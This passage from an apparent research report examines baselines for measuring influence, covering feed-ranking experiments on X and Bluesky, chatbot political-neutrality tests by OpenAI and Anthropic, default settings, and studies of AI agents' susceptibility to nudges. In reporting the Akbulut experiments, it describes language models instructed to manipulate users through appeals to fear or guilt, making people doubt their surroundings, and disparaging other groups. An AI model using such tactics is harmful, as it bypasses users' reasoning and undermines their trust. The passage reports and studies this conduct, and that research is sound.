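Researchers can avoid this problem by controlling the ranking. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, did so on X without the company's help. For ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, they used a language model to find posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and moved them up or down in the feeds of 1,256 people. Moving these posts changed how people felt about the other party. The experiment could show this even though its baseline, X's own ranked feed, was not neutral.

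A team led by William Brady of Northwestern University built three feeds for the social network Bluesky. According to the university's account of the study, *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), 2,000 users spent the eight weeks around the 2024 election on a feed designed for engagement, a chronological feed, or one that limited the influence of extreme and very frequent posters. The engagement feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election and nearly 80% more after it. Its users also came to see more hostility between the parties, although they did not post, like or share differently.

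The jump from 37% to nearly 80% shows why any measurement of how much engagement ranking amplifies outrage needs a date. An engagement ranking depends on what people post and react to, so the same kind of software can amplify outrage more in one month than in another.

The third feed, a second point of comparison, consistently contained less toxic and outraged content than the engagement feed, and after the election its users enjoyed Bluesky more than the engagement feed's users did. The engagement feed therefore looks worse on outrage than either alternative. However, Bluesky's users lean left, and the study lasted only two months.

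### Switching ranking on and off at X

None of these experiments shows whether removing a ranking has the opposite effect to introducing it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that tested both changes on X in the summer of 2023, when users could choose between a ranked feed, which was the default, and a chronological one. The researchers recruited active users in the US through the polling company YouGov, asked which feed they had been using, and paid them to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, 76% had started on the ranked feed and 24% on the chronological one.

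This created two experiments, one among people who started on the chronological feed and one among people who started on the ranked feed. Each compared those who switched to the other feed with those who stayed. The table gives the results in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean more engagement, more conservative views or, in the last row, stronger partisanship and hostility.

| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
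|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| All policy and news questions combined | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Partisanship and hostility to the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |

All the effects of switching the ranking on were statistically significant except the last, and none of the effects of switching it off were. Switching it on typically moved answers to individual questions by about 5 to 7 percentage points. Among those who switched to the ranked feed, 41% had a negative view of Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33% of those who stayed on the chronological one.

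If removing the ranking simply undid its effect, the combined index should have fallen by about 0.12. Instead, it rose by 0.02. This half of the study had three times as many participants as the other, so Gauthier and colleagues would probably have detected a drop of about 0.12.

The results are averages over everyone the researchers assigned to a feed, including the roughly 15% who said they had not stuck to it. The effects seem to come mainly from Republicans and independents, since Democrats' views hardly changed. The figures describe one platform in one summer, and X may have changed its ranking since then.

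### Why switching off did not undo the effect

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the accounts people followed. They used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts that some participants would see on each feed. On the ranked feed, posts from news organisations were 58% less common, while posts from political activists were 27% more common, conservative posts 20% more common and liberal posts only 3% more common.

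People who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative activists. Those who switched away from it kept following the accounts they already followed. A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, so posts from activists a user found and followed through the ranked feed would still appear after she switched it off.

In an invented example, a woman follows 20 accounts that each post once a day. Two belong to conservative activists, so activists supply 10% of her chronological feed. She then uses a ranked feed for seven weeks and follows five more of these activists she finds there, who also post once a day. When she returns to the chronological feed, 7 of her 25 accounts belong to activists, and their share is 28%. Anyone who compared the ranked feed with her new chronological feed would miss this increase.

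Participants' real chronological feeds showed the same pattern. After seven weeks with the ranking on, these feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting throughout. This matches Lum and Lazovich's prediction that past ranking would alter the chronological baseline.

### People who had already left the default

The people who started on the chronological feed differed from those who started on the ranked one. X gave everyone the ranked feed by default, so the 24% who started on the chronological feed had changed a setting, which few users do. They were slightly older, more often white, more likely to have a degree, and more interested in news. Such people may respond more strongly to a ranked feed, in which case the asymmetry would come from who they were and not from the order in which they used the feeds.

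This affects the comparison between the two groups but not the results within each, because the researchers assigned feeds at random within each group. To check the comparison, Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to match the other in age, education and similar characteristics, and the results held. They also used those characteristics to predict who would have started on the chronological feed, and found that people who merely resembled its users did not respond differently to switching.

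These checks cover only characteristics that the researchers recorded. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that people who want more control over what they see might both choose the chronological feed and react differently to new content. The change in followed accounts is good evidence that ranking has lasting effects, but it doesn't show how much of the asymmetry those effects explain.

A further experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers could switch people who use the chronological feed to the ranked one for seven weeks, then return a random half to the chronological feed. If that half kept its new views, the order of events would be the likely cause, because both halves would contain the same kinds of people.

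### Two meanings of "without the ranking"

If past exposure does explain much of the asymmetry, what a user would think without the ranking depends on whether she switches it off today or never switched it on. On X, switching it off had almost no effect on political views, but even seven weeks of ranking made a measurable difference compared with never switching it on. Krakovna and colleagues faced the same choice when they asked whether the baseline for an AI agent should be doing nothing from the start or doing nothing only at its latest step.

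The choice of baseline matters for any rule about decisions people would not otherwise have made. A platform could switch off its ranking for a random group, find no change in their opinions, and report that the ranking has no influence. The finding would be accurate, but it would show only that switching the ranking off has little effect. The Meta experiment can be read the same way, because it tested people who already had ranked feeds. It doesn't follow that Facebook's ranking had changed their views earlier, since Facebook and X differ in their content, users and owners' aims.

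For the same reason, a chronological option would not necessarily return users to the views they would have had without a ranked feed. The option might still be worth having for other reasons, such as letting people decide what they see from now on.

It is also harder to compare users with people who never had the ranking. X's chronological users in 2023 may have spent years on the ranked feed, so the 0.12 measures the effect of seven more weeks on people whose earlier exposure is unknown. Twitter's 1% came much closer to a group without exposure, but only because the company had set them aside in 2016, before its ranked feed reached everyone else. To measure the full effect of a new ranking, a platform has to set aside such a group before launch, and even those users will see what everyone else shares.

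## Whether an AI system's answer can be phrased neutrally

Unlike a feed, which ranks posts that other people wrote, a chatbot writes the text its user reads. Suppose a town is about to vote on closing its high street to cars, and a resident asks a chatbot whether this is a good idea.

The chatbot has to select some considerations and leave out others. Without cars, the street would probably be quieter and safer to walk along, but disabled drivers would find it harder to reach and the shops might lose trade. The chatbot could also mention options that aren't on the ballot, such as closing the street only at weekends. It has to put one side's arguments first. Its wording matters too, since "closing the street to cars" and "opening the street to pedestrians" describe the same plan. An argument illustrated with a story about a bankrupt shopkeeper takes up more of the reply than one made in six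 words, and readers may remember it for longer. The reply also has to express some degree of confidence, for example by stating that shops will lose trade or that some shopkeepers fear they will.

A simple rule of balance leaves most of this open. If there are five good arguments on each side and the reply must give two from each, there are 10 × 10 = 100 possible selections. Any four arguments can come in 24 orders, and there are two ways to describe the plan, so the number of replies that follow the rule is

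100 × 24 × 2 = 4,800

The 4,800 versions don't include variations in how long each argument is or how confident it sounds. An undecided resident's vote may depend on which version they read, though a resident who owns a shop on the street may well vote the same way after reading any of them.

Accuracy rules out some replies. If good studies of similar towns found that trade rose, it is wrong to say that shops will lose trade, and the strength of the evidence limits how confident the reply should sound. But accuracy can't determine which of several true statements to make, or which to make first.

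### Refusal is an arrangement too

The chatbot could refuse to answer, but it would still have to word the refusal. "I can't discuss this topic" may suggest that the question is improper, while a refusal that links to the council's website sends the resident to whatever the council has written. A resident who gets no help may stay at home on voting day, or vote to keep the street as it is because she knows what that is like. If many people react this way, refusing favours the status quo.

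Fisher and colleagues point out that refusing only one side's requests also makes a system biased overall, even if each refusal looks harmless. For example, a chatbot might write speeches for closing the street but decline to write any against it.

### Why Fisher and colleagues think neutrality is impossible

Fisher and colleagues define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. They argue that every answer takes a position, because even a commitment to neutrality affirms values such as tolerance and civility. The midpoint between left and right is not neutral, since moderate views are also a political position. In the town's case, a chatbot that recommends closing the street only at weekends has proposed a third policy. Taking no position isn't neutral either, because inaction favours the stronger side.

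They add that nobody could confirm that a system was neutral, because the consequences of an answer are uncertain and a decision-maker's true intentions are hidden. There are technical obstacles too. The text that models learn from has biases, and so do the people who rate their answers. Because models produce words partly at random, a model that is neutral on average could still sometimes give a biased answer.

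These reasons are not equally strong. Being hard to confirm doesn't make neutrality impossible, and experiments can at least estimate how one answer affects people compared with another. The point about tolerance matters only to someone who wants neutrality about everything. A resident who wants a chatbot to be neutral between two campaigns can still let it favour civility. Fisher and colleagues similarly allow that a narrower neutrality, about how people justify political principles, may be possible for those who share values such as tolerance.

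They also doubt that neutrality is always desirable. Many users prefer models that share their views. And if one side of a debate has worse evidence, giving both sides equal space may mean including misinformation.

### Eight ways to approximate it

Fisher and colleagues propose eight ways to approximate neutrality. Four concern a single answer, three concern a system's behaviour across many answers, and one concerns all the systems on the market. They rate each for usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and users' control over the information they get, but not for how much it influences people. The last column of the table adds a rough judgement of that influence.

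| Approximation | What it involves | Effect on influence |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declining to answer | Probably reduces it |
| Avoidance | Giving related information without answering the question | May reduce it |
| Reasonable pluralism | Presenting all reasonable viewpoints | Evens it out between viewpoints |
| Output transparency | Labelling a biased answer as biased | Discloses it |
| Uniform neutrality | Answering consistently, whoever asks and whichever side the topic concerns | Evens it out between users |
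| Reflective neutrality | Mirroring the user's own bias | Probably strengthens the user's existing views |
| System transparency | Publishing a system's overall biases | Discloses it |
| Neutrality through diversity | Having many systems with different biases | Evens it out if people use several |

Phrasing a useful answer neutrally is difficult. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks what share of the budget should go to schools. A reply that gives only the ages of schoolchildren is safe but useless. A reply that gives the current share, say 30%, is more useful, but the user may take it as an endorsement of that figure.

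Reasonable pluralism depends on which viewpoints count as reasonable, a term that Rawls deliberately left vague. Fisher and colleagues warn that long lists of viewpoints can overwhelm readers, and that presenting weak views alongside strong ones can make both look equally credible. Any of the 4,800 replies about the high street could pass as pluralist. Reasonable pluralism stops a chatbot from arguing for only one side, but an undecided reader still depends just as much on the order and wording.

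Disclosing a model's bias does not remove its influence. Fisher and colleagues cite an experiment in which models influenced people's political decisions even when the people knew about the bias. They still recommend a "Political Nutrition Label" that would list a system's leanings on, for example, economic and social questions, with separate labels for different countries. Such a label needs a baseline, because a system can lean left only relative to a political centre, which differs between countries.

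Of the approximations Fisher and colleagues rate, uniform neutrality does best. It fails only on the user's control, while each of the others fails on two criteria. Its formal definition requires only that a system give roughly the same response to the same question, whatever it knows about the user. A chatbot that told every resident to vote for closing the street would meet this definition, so the definition doesn't limit how far a system can sway people. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that uniform answers can still be biased.

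Reflective neutrality is close to the opposite of uniform neutrality, since it means giving left-wing users left-leaning answers and right-wing users right-leaning ones. The name comes from a practice in therapy, where the therapist repeats a patient's thoughts back to avoid adding her own. A chatbot goes beyond this practice when it supplies new arguments for what a user already believes.

Fisher and colleagues also checked how four models, all since replaced by newer ones, approximated neutrality. On questions of political opinion, OpenAI's GPT-4o presented several viewpoints in 99.3% of its answers. DeepSeek's R1 gave biased answers 20.8% of the time, and Meta's Llama 3.3 8.1% of the time. For questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the researchers wanted a direct answer. GPT-4o gave one 64.6% of the time, but Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints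 68.8% of the time and avoided the question another 16.7% of the time. Whether Claude's responses were at fault depends on whether questions about, say, freedom from torture have more than one reasonable side. A developer has to decide which questions are contested before it can decide how to balance the answers.

GPT-4o classified the answers, and human checks of small samples found only 75% agreement, so small differences between the models mean little. The percentages also describe the form of the answers, not their effect on readers.

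### What the chatbot's answer is compared with

To measure how answers affect readers, researchers need a comparison group that reads something else or nothing. In a hypothetical case, 40% of residents who get no information support closing the street, compared with 46% of those who read a balanced leaflet. Among those who ask the chatbot, support is 50% if its answer gives the arguments against first and 54% if it gives the arguments for first.

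The last version of the answer therefore influences 14, 8 or 4 residents in 100, depending on the comparison. The 14 includes the effect of everything people learned from the chatbot, the 8 is the chatbot's effect beyond that of a leaflet, and the 4 is the effect of the order. Someone who accuses the chatbot of slanted phrasing needs the comparison that gives 4, provided that both versions contain the same facts.

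The experiments by Akbulut and colleagues allow two such comparisons, one between the model and the one-sided cards, and one between the model with and without instructions to manipulate. The researchers also gave participants chances to act on their views, such as by signing a petition or investing a bonus. The table lists the statistically significant differences.

| Topic | Model compared with cards | Manipulative version compared with the other |
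|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions changed more beliefs and won more petition signatures | No difference |
| Finance | Both versions changed more beliefs and led more people to invest | Strengthened more beliefs |
| Health | Manipulative version reversed more beliefs; the other strengthened fewer | Reversed more beliefs |

In public policy, the model clearly influenced people when the cards were the baseline, but its manipulative instructions had no detectable influence when the baseline was the same model without them. A company could truthfully quote either result.

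A model's measured effect also depends on how persuasive the cards are. Akbulut and colleagues found that the cards were unusually effective on health topics, perhaps because they looked like reviews from focus groups, while the policy cards looked like summaries of search results. In an invented example, a model strengthens the beliefs of 50% of its users, which is odds of 1. If the cards do so for 40% of readers, their odds are 2/3, and the ratio of the model's odds to theirs is 1.5. If more convincing cards do so for 60%, their odds are 1.5 and the ratio falls to about 0.67. The model would seem to make stronger beliefs more likely in one study and less likely in the other, although it behaved identically in both.

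Some of the manipulative tactics may have backfired. People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it made them doubt their surroundings or disparaged other groups. These are only correlations, and the model may have turned to fear and guilt with people who were already resisting.

Facts seem to be a stronger influence. Akbulut and colleagues summarise two 2025 experiments on political persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues found that packing replies with facts persuaded people more than personalising them or using a larger model. Lin and colleagues found that AI agents persuaded voters in the US, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

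If so, removing loaded words from an answer may do little to reduce its influence. A calm reply that gives ten accurate facts for closing the street and two against could persuade more residents than an emotional reply, while looking more neutral. This influence is not necessarily bad, since people often should change their minds when they learn relevant facts. But it means that the selection of facts matters at least as much as the tone.

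### How OpenAI and Anthropic test their models

Developers mostly test the answers, not their effect on users. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally liberal to emotionally conservative. On the US border, for example, the neutral question asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The emotionally conservative one describes an invasion and asks why the country doesn't use its military.

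A second model scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 0 is the least biased. It checks for five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's slant, presenting political opinions as the answering model's own, covering one side more than others, and refusing without good reason. By this standard, refusal and mirroring the user can both count as bias, though Fisher and colleagues list both as ways to approximate neutrality.

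OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models had bias scores about 30% lower than earlier models. The worst averages among the earlier models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. Emotional questions produced more bias than calm ones, and charged liberal questions produced the most. The reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero either.

OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers showed any sign of political bias. That share covers answers on all subjects, including recipes and computer code. If one answer in 100 were about politics, the share of political answers showing bias could be as high as 1%.

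Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test based on symmetry, which uses 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing sides of 150 topics. One request might be for an essay supporting a Democratic health policy, and the other for an essay supporting a Republican one. A model then grades whether the two answers are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score.

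In the first published results, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, xAI's Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. In September 2026, Anthropic reported 98.3% for Claude Mythos 5.1 without any special instructions, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, while refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from a machine-run news site, reports that Anthropic's October figure for three Claude 5.5 models was 99%. The site also tested two of those models on 36 prompt pairs of its own, and a judge from outside Anthropic rated 34 to 36 of the pairs even-handed.

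The scores depend partly on the judge. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, as judge, sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but never did what the user asked. GPT-5 and the Claude judge differed most on Llama 4. Human judges agreed with one another 85% of the time, while the models agreed with one another at least 92% of the time.

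### Equal treatment can still move people

An advantage of a symmetry test is that it needs no baseline for users' opinions. Like Patten's neutrality of treatment, it compares what each side gets, so it can detect a model that argues well for one party and badly for the other, even if nobody knows what voters would have thought without the model.

For the same reason, it can't show how much a model influences people. Suppose 100 residents ask for the best case for closing the street and 100 ask for the best case against, and each answer persuades 20 of its readers to switch sides. The answers are equally good, so the model gets full marks, and the vote totals stay the same even though 40 people have changed their votes.

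A model that treats both sides equally can also change the result. If 900 residents ask for the case in favour of the closure, 100 ask for the case against, and each case persuades a fifth of those who ask for it, the closure gains 180 supporters and 20 opponents, a net gain of 160 votes.

Anthropic's test includes requests to convince the user of a given position, and Anthropic attributes Mythos 5.1's improvement partly to more even treatment of these requests. A model can become more even by arguing less well for the side it used to favour or by arguing better for the other side. The second method increases the model's influence as well as its score.

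Anthropic also measures how often answers acknowledge opposing views, which might limit the answers' influence. In 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did this in 46% of answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%, so most answers from these highly even-handed models did not. That is understandable when the user has asked for a persuasive essay, because repeated objections would weaken it.

A test with two sides also leaves out people with other views, such as residents who want the street closed only at weekends. Anthropic lists as further limits that the test covers mainly American politics, evaluates one answer at a time and weights every topic equally, and that there is no agreed definition of political bias.

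### Different tests, different verdicts

Other tests from 2026 measure something else, and their results differ. KTRH's *AI Has An Opinion And It Usually Leans Left* (2026) reports that The Washington Post found in August that leading models consistently favoured left-leaning arguments on controversial questions. In October, Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reported on about 148,000 texts that six models wrote on 107 Swedish political issues. The researchers compared the texts with the parties' positions in that autumn's election. Five models usually ended up near the middle, while Grok stood out on migration, crime and gender.

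The baseline in the Swedish study is the range of party positions, so if several parties moved right, the same texts would appear to have moved left. Texts in the middle can also influence readers, for instance by drawing them away from both ends of the range.

In another study, researchers at the design studio Convovo asked Grok and GPT whom to vote for in nearly 500 US midterm races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), Grok picked the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT picked the Democrat in 97%. OpenAI replied that the test used a tool for developers and did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

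The instruction not to hedge ruled out refusal, avoidance and pluralism, so the study shows which way the models lean when they have to choose, but not how often they would choose without that instruction. A model that picked each party's candidate in half the races would have looked perfectly balanced while still telling every voter whom to support.

Selection also began before the models wrote anything, because both searched the web first. Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide for 39% of its answers and posts on X for 41%.

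Fisher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most models leaned liberal and that a diverse range had yet to emerge. Grok and GPT agreed on fewer than 10% of the races, so the market now offers at least some diversity. This evens out the influence on a voter who asks both, but a voter who asks only one gets recommendations for the same party almost every time, Republican or Democratic depending on the model.

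Developers could instead judge neutrality by how users perceive the answers. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes work by the political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors, who found that users overwhelmingly saw left-leaning slants in some of the most popular models. A small change to the instructions made many models' answers more neutral, and more users trusted them. But perceived slant is a poor measure of influence. People may be wary of an answer that seems slanted and accept one that seems fair, so a change that makes answers look more neutral could also make them more persuasive.

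How much this matters depends on what people ask. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) found, in a sample of 250,000 conversations from one week, that about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. People more often wanted information, such as where candidates stood on an issue. Answers to those questions also have to be ordered and worded in some way.

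Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) adds that people were much more likely to ask for help deciding in low-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. The vote on the high street would be such a contest. Many voters in these contests have no firm view and no party label to guide them, so the order and wording of an answer may sway them more, as ballot order did in California's primaries.

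## What AI systems do by default

Three kinds of default can affect which savings plan a woman gets when she asks an AI assistant to find her one: product settings, the assistant's behaviour when its instructions don't cover something, and the choices it makes on her behalf. The company behind the assistant has already decided which model answers her and whether it remembers her earlier conversations. She hasn't said how much risk she would accept, so the assistant has to ask or guess. If she also lets it open the account, it will come across any boxes the bank has ticked in advance.

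### Settings that anyone can change

With memory on, the assistant might recall that a customer was worried about her rent in March and recommend the safer plan. With memory off, it might recommend whatever suits most customers. She can change the setting, but the company has to choose the default, and many people keep the default, as most participants in the X experiment had done with the ranked feed.

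Experiments on search engines show more clearly why people stay. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, recruited 2,354 desktop users, 96% of whom did most of their searches on Google. When they required some of the Google users to pick a search engine, only 1.2% picked Bing, which suggests that almost all of them wanted Google.

The researchers offered another group $10 to make Bing their default for two days, and 81% accepted. Two months later, with no further instructions, 46% of those who accepted were still using Bing. Of these, 38% said they preferred it, while 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or been too lazy. So roughly one in five of the people who took the $10 were still using Bing out of inertia.

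The researchers offered another group $10 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked them to choose freely. Of the Google users in this group, 58% took the offer, and a third of those then chose to keep Bing. That is about 19% of the group's Google users, compared with 1.2% of the people who chose without having tried it. The result of an active choice can therefore depend heavily on what earlier defaults have let people try, much as a chronological feed depends on the accounts a ranked feed led people to follow.

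These results show why a default isn't neutral just because users can change it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that the cost of switching is negligible, but that 34% of users persistently ignore the setting. Others never learn that they might like the alternative. Reversing the default would not make it neutral either. In their simulation, making Bing the default on every browser raised its share by 39 percentage points and left each consumer $73 a year worse off, because many would keep using Bing despite strongly preferring Google. Starting everyone on Bing and showing a choice screen later cut Google's share by 15 percentage points and left consumers about as well off as before.

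Choice screens can have larger effects than the 1.2% suggests. Since March 2024, the EU's Digital Markets Act has required Apple and Google to offer phone users a choice of browser. *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage* (Akesson, Amlani and colleagues, 2026) compared daily Firefox use in the 27 EU countries with use in 43 others. Starting 15 months after the rule took effect, Firefox use was 113% higher on iPhones and iPads than it would have been without the rule, and 12% higher on Android. Apple showed the screen to existing users, while Google mostly showed it on new Android devices. Two of the researchers work for Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and supplied the data.

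The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because one reports a share of users and the other reports growth. A browser that rises from 1% of users to 2.1% has more than doubled, although only about 1 person in 100 has switched to it.

A choice screen also has to list the options in some order. In Mozilla's *Can Browser Choice Screens Be Effective?*, 12,000 people in Germany, Spain and Poland set up a realistic virtual device, with the browsers listed in random order. Moving from first place to fourth reduced Chrome's share by 7 percentage points, or 11% of its share. Browsers that came pre-set on the device lost 6 points, or 38% of their share. Randomising the order spreads the advantage of first place across browsers, but each person still sees one of them first.

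The designers also had to decide what the screens would show and when they would appear. According to the study's registration, *The effect of active choice screens on users' choice*, some screens offered 12 browsers and others 5, some added star ratings and descriptions, and one appeared only when people first opened their browser. An AI company that asks new users whether they want memory switched on has to make similar decisions, including whether to call it "memory" or "keeping a record of your conversations".

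### Written rules for unwritten instructions

Users rarely specify everything they want, so developers write rules for what their models should do when instructions leave something out. OpenAI publishes its rules as the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models.

In the December 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI aims to maximise users' autonomy and their ability to customise the model. Many of the spec's rules are defaults that a developer or user can override. For example, the model should normally take an objective point of view, but a user can ask for a one-sided essay. OpenAI also forbids its models to pursue an agenda of their own by steering users. Its examples of steering include manipulation, hiding relevant facts, emphasising viewpoints selectively and refusing to discuss controversial topics.

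Every answer emphasises some things over others, but OpenAI's rule can still be followed because it applies only to emphasis that serves an agenda. It therefore requires a neutral aim. OpenAI also accepts that saying nothing is not automatically neutral, since it lists refusal as a possible form of steering.

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, treats Claude's defaults as its best judgement of how to act in a given context without further information. Businesses and users can adjust many of these defaults. On contested political questions, Anthropic wants Claude to give balanced information, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones and generally keep its own opinions to itself. Anthropic also tells Claude not to assume that an unhelpful answer is safe.

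Anthropic defines manipulation as influencing people by means that bypass their rational agency. It adds, as a rule of thumb, that something has probably gone wrong if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. Neither test requires a neutral baseline, but an influence can pass both and still strongly affect what people choose. An assistant could comfortably disclose that it lists savings plans alphabetically, and the order could still lead some customers to choose the first plan.

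Another part of the constitution does need a comparison. Anthropic wants users to rely on Claude only in ways they would endorse on reflection. This standard is little help with someone like Mary, who would approve of whichever health plan she was given.

Both companies assume that some ways of answering are more neutral than others. They don't need to assume that an answer can have no influence, because they mostly judge a model by its aims and methods. A model could therefore follow either document faithfully without its developer knowing how many people its answers sway.

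### Asking the user each time

An assistant could avoid guessing by asking about everything the user has left open. The traveller who wants a flight to Lisbon would then have to answer questions about price, airline, baggage and departure time. If she delegates 20 such tasks a day and answers four questions per task, at 15 seconds each, she will spend 20 minutes a day on them. She may well have delegated the tasks to save that time.

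The assistant has to choose how to word its questions. "Would you like to add a suitcase?" makes hand luggage sound normal, while "Can you manage without a suitcase?" makes it sound like a sacrifice. The assistant also decides which details to ask about, and the user may never think about the others.

The assistant can instead make an assumption and tell her about it, for instance that it has chosen hand luggage only and that a suitcase would cost €30 more. She then at least learns that there was a choice. But the assumption is still a default, and the search experiment suggests that some people will leave it unchanged even if they would prefer something else.

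An AI system should therefore ask more when a mistake would matter more. It can guess whether a user wants a window seat, since a wrong guess hardly matters, but it should ask before buying a non-refundable ticket or choosing a five-year savings plan. Anthropic similarly advises Claude to look for ways to keep working during long tasks, such as making its choices clear and reversible, because waiting for a person can waste a lot of time.

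The number of options the assistant recommends can also influence the user's choice. A single recommendation saves her effort but may sway her more than a list of three would. A list lets her compare options, though she may take whichever comes first.

### Models as choosers

When an assistant acts on a website, it becomes a chooser and faces defaults that other companies have set. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) tested eight models on a game that other researchers had designed for people. Players see a table of baskets that contain different numbers of prizes. The numbers are hidden, and players lose points for each one they reveal, so a good player reveals a few and then picks a basket. In one version, the game began by suggesting a basket chosen at random. People took the suggestion 37% of the time, while the models took it between 62% and 99%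 of the time.

The researchers later extended the work to 14 models in *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026). One version of the game offered a default basket that the player could accept or decline. People chose that basket 51% of the time when the game didn't offer it as the default and 88% when it did. GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3 Mini always accepted the default. Stronger reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, did not differ significantly from people.

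Following the default was often sensible, because it was the basket with the most prizes in total. People's average score rose from 161 points to 175 when they had a default, and nearly all the models scored between 175 and 179 with one. The random suggestions had no such benefit, yet many models still followed them more often than people did. Researchers can tell whether a nudge helped in this game because the points determine which basket is best, but there is no comparable measure of the best savings plan for a customer who hasn't said what she wants.

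Letting a model reason for longer made it less likely to accept the default. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 accepted the default 99% of the time, but with medium reasoning it did so less often than people did. Cherep and colleagues estimate that low reasoning effort cost nearly 30 times as much as minimal effort, and medium effort over 100 times as much. A company that wants cheap agents may therefore get agents that are easier to sway.

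### Shopping on a user's behalf

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports a more realistic test, in which 17 models chose between pairs of products in a simulated online shop, in more than 80,000 trials. The researchers varied which product the model viewed first and added lines such as "This product is a best seller!" They also gave 30 people the same pairs.

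The added lines made people 9.9 percentage points more likely to choose a product, compared with 37.2 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 30.7 for GPT-4o. But nine of the 17 models responded less to the lines than people did, so the results do not show that models are always easier to nudge. Some of those nine had other weaknesses. GPT-4.1 Nano, for example, hardly responded to the added lines but was 89 percentage points more likely to choose a product if it viewed that product first.

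When the researchers gave both products the same price and rating, the effect of the added lines rose to 55.9 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 62.1 for GPT-4o. A large effect is less alarming in this case, because a model with no other reason to prefer either product might as well choose the best seller. No people took part in this version, so it's unclear how their choices would have compared.

Telling the models what the user wanted made a large difference. When the researchers said that the user didn't trust expert recommendations, the effect of the added lines nearly disappeared. When they said that the user valued such recommendations highly, the models followed the lines almost every time. Users can therefore protect themselves by saying what matters to them, but a casual remark may outweigh everything else. If a user says "I'm on a tight budget", for example, the model may give too little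 weight to quality.

*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* tested six newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, as agents that operate a web browser. In a mock online grocery store, 3,600 agents each chose between two products in each of six categories. A third found one product in each pair already selected, a third saw one labelled as having the highest customer satisfaction, and the rest saw neither.

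The researchers designated one product of each pair for half the agents and the other product for the rest, so without a nudge, agents chose the designated product about half the time, regardless of which products the models tended to choose. When the designated product was pre-selected, agents kept it 92% of the time with reasoning switched off, which fell to 86% with high reasoning effort. When it had the satisfaction label, they chose it 96% of the time with reasoning off, which rose to 98% with high effort.

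The averages hide large differences between models. With high reasoning effort, Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the pre-selected product 48% of the time, down from 84%, so the default had almost no effect on it. GPT-5.4-mini followed the satisfaction label 99% of the time, up from 91%. Following the label may be reasonable, since the agents' only instruction was to buy their preferred products for a meal with friends. A pre-ticked box gives an agent much less reason to choose a product, unless the agent takes it as advice.

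### The wording of a default

The effect of a default on a model also depends on the sentence that introduces it. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, gave seven models two games. In one, the model decided how many tokens, from 0 to 30, to take from a shared pool. In the other, it decided how many to contribute to a joint project. The researchers could read the probability that a model assigned to each number, so they could calculate how much showing a default d changed the probability of choosing it:

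pull = P(d | default d shown) − P(d | no default shown)

A pull of 0 means the default did not change the probability of d, and a pull of 1 means it raised that probability from 0 to 1. The table gives the average pull for four ways of introducing the default. In every version, the model was free to choose another number.

| How the prompt introduced the default | Taking from the pool | Contributing to the project |
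|---|---|---|
| Pre-selected, but you can change it | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Pre-filled, and you may keep it or choose another | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Shown by default, but select whatever you prefer | 0.42 | 0.15 |
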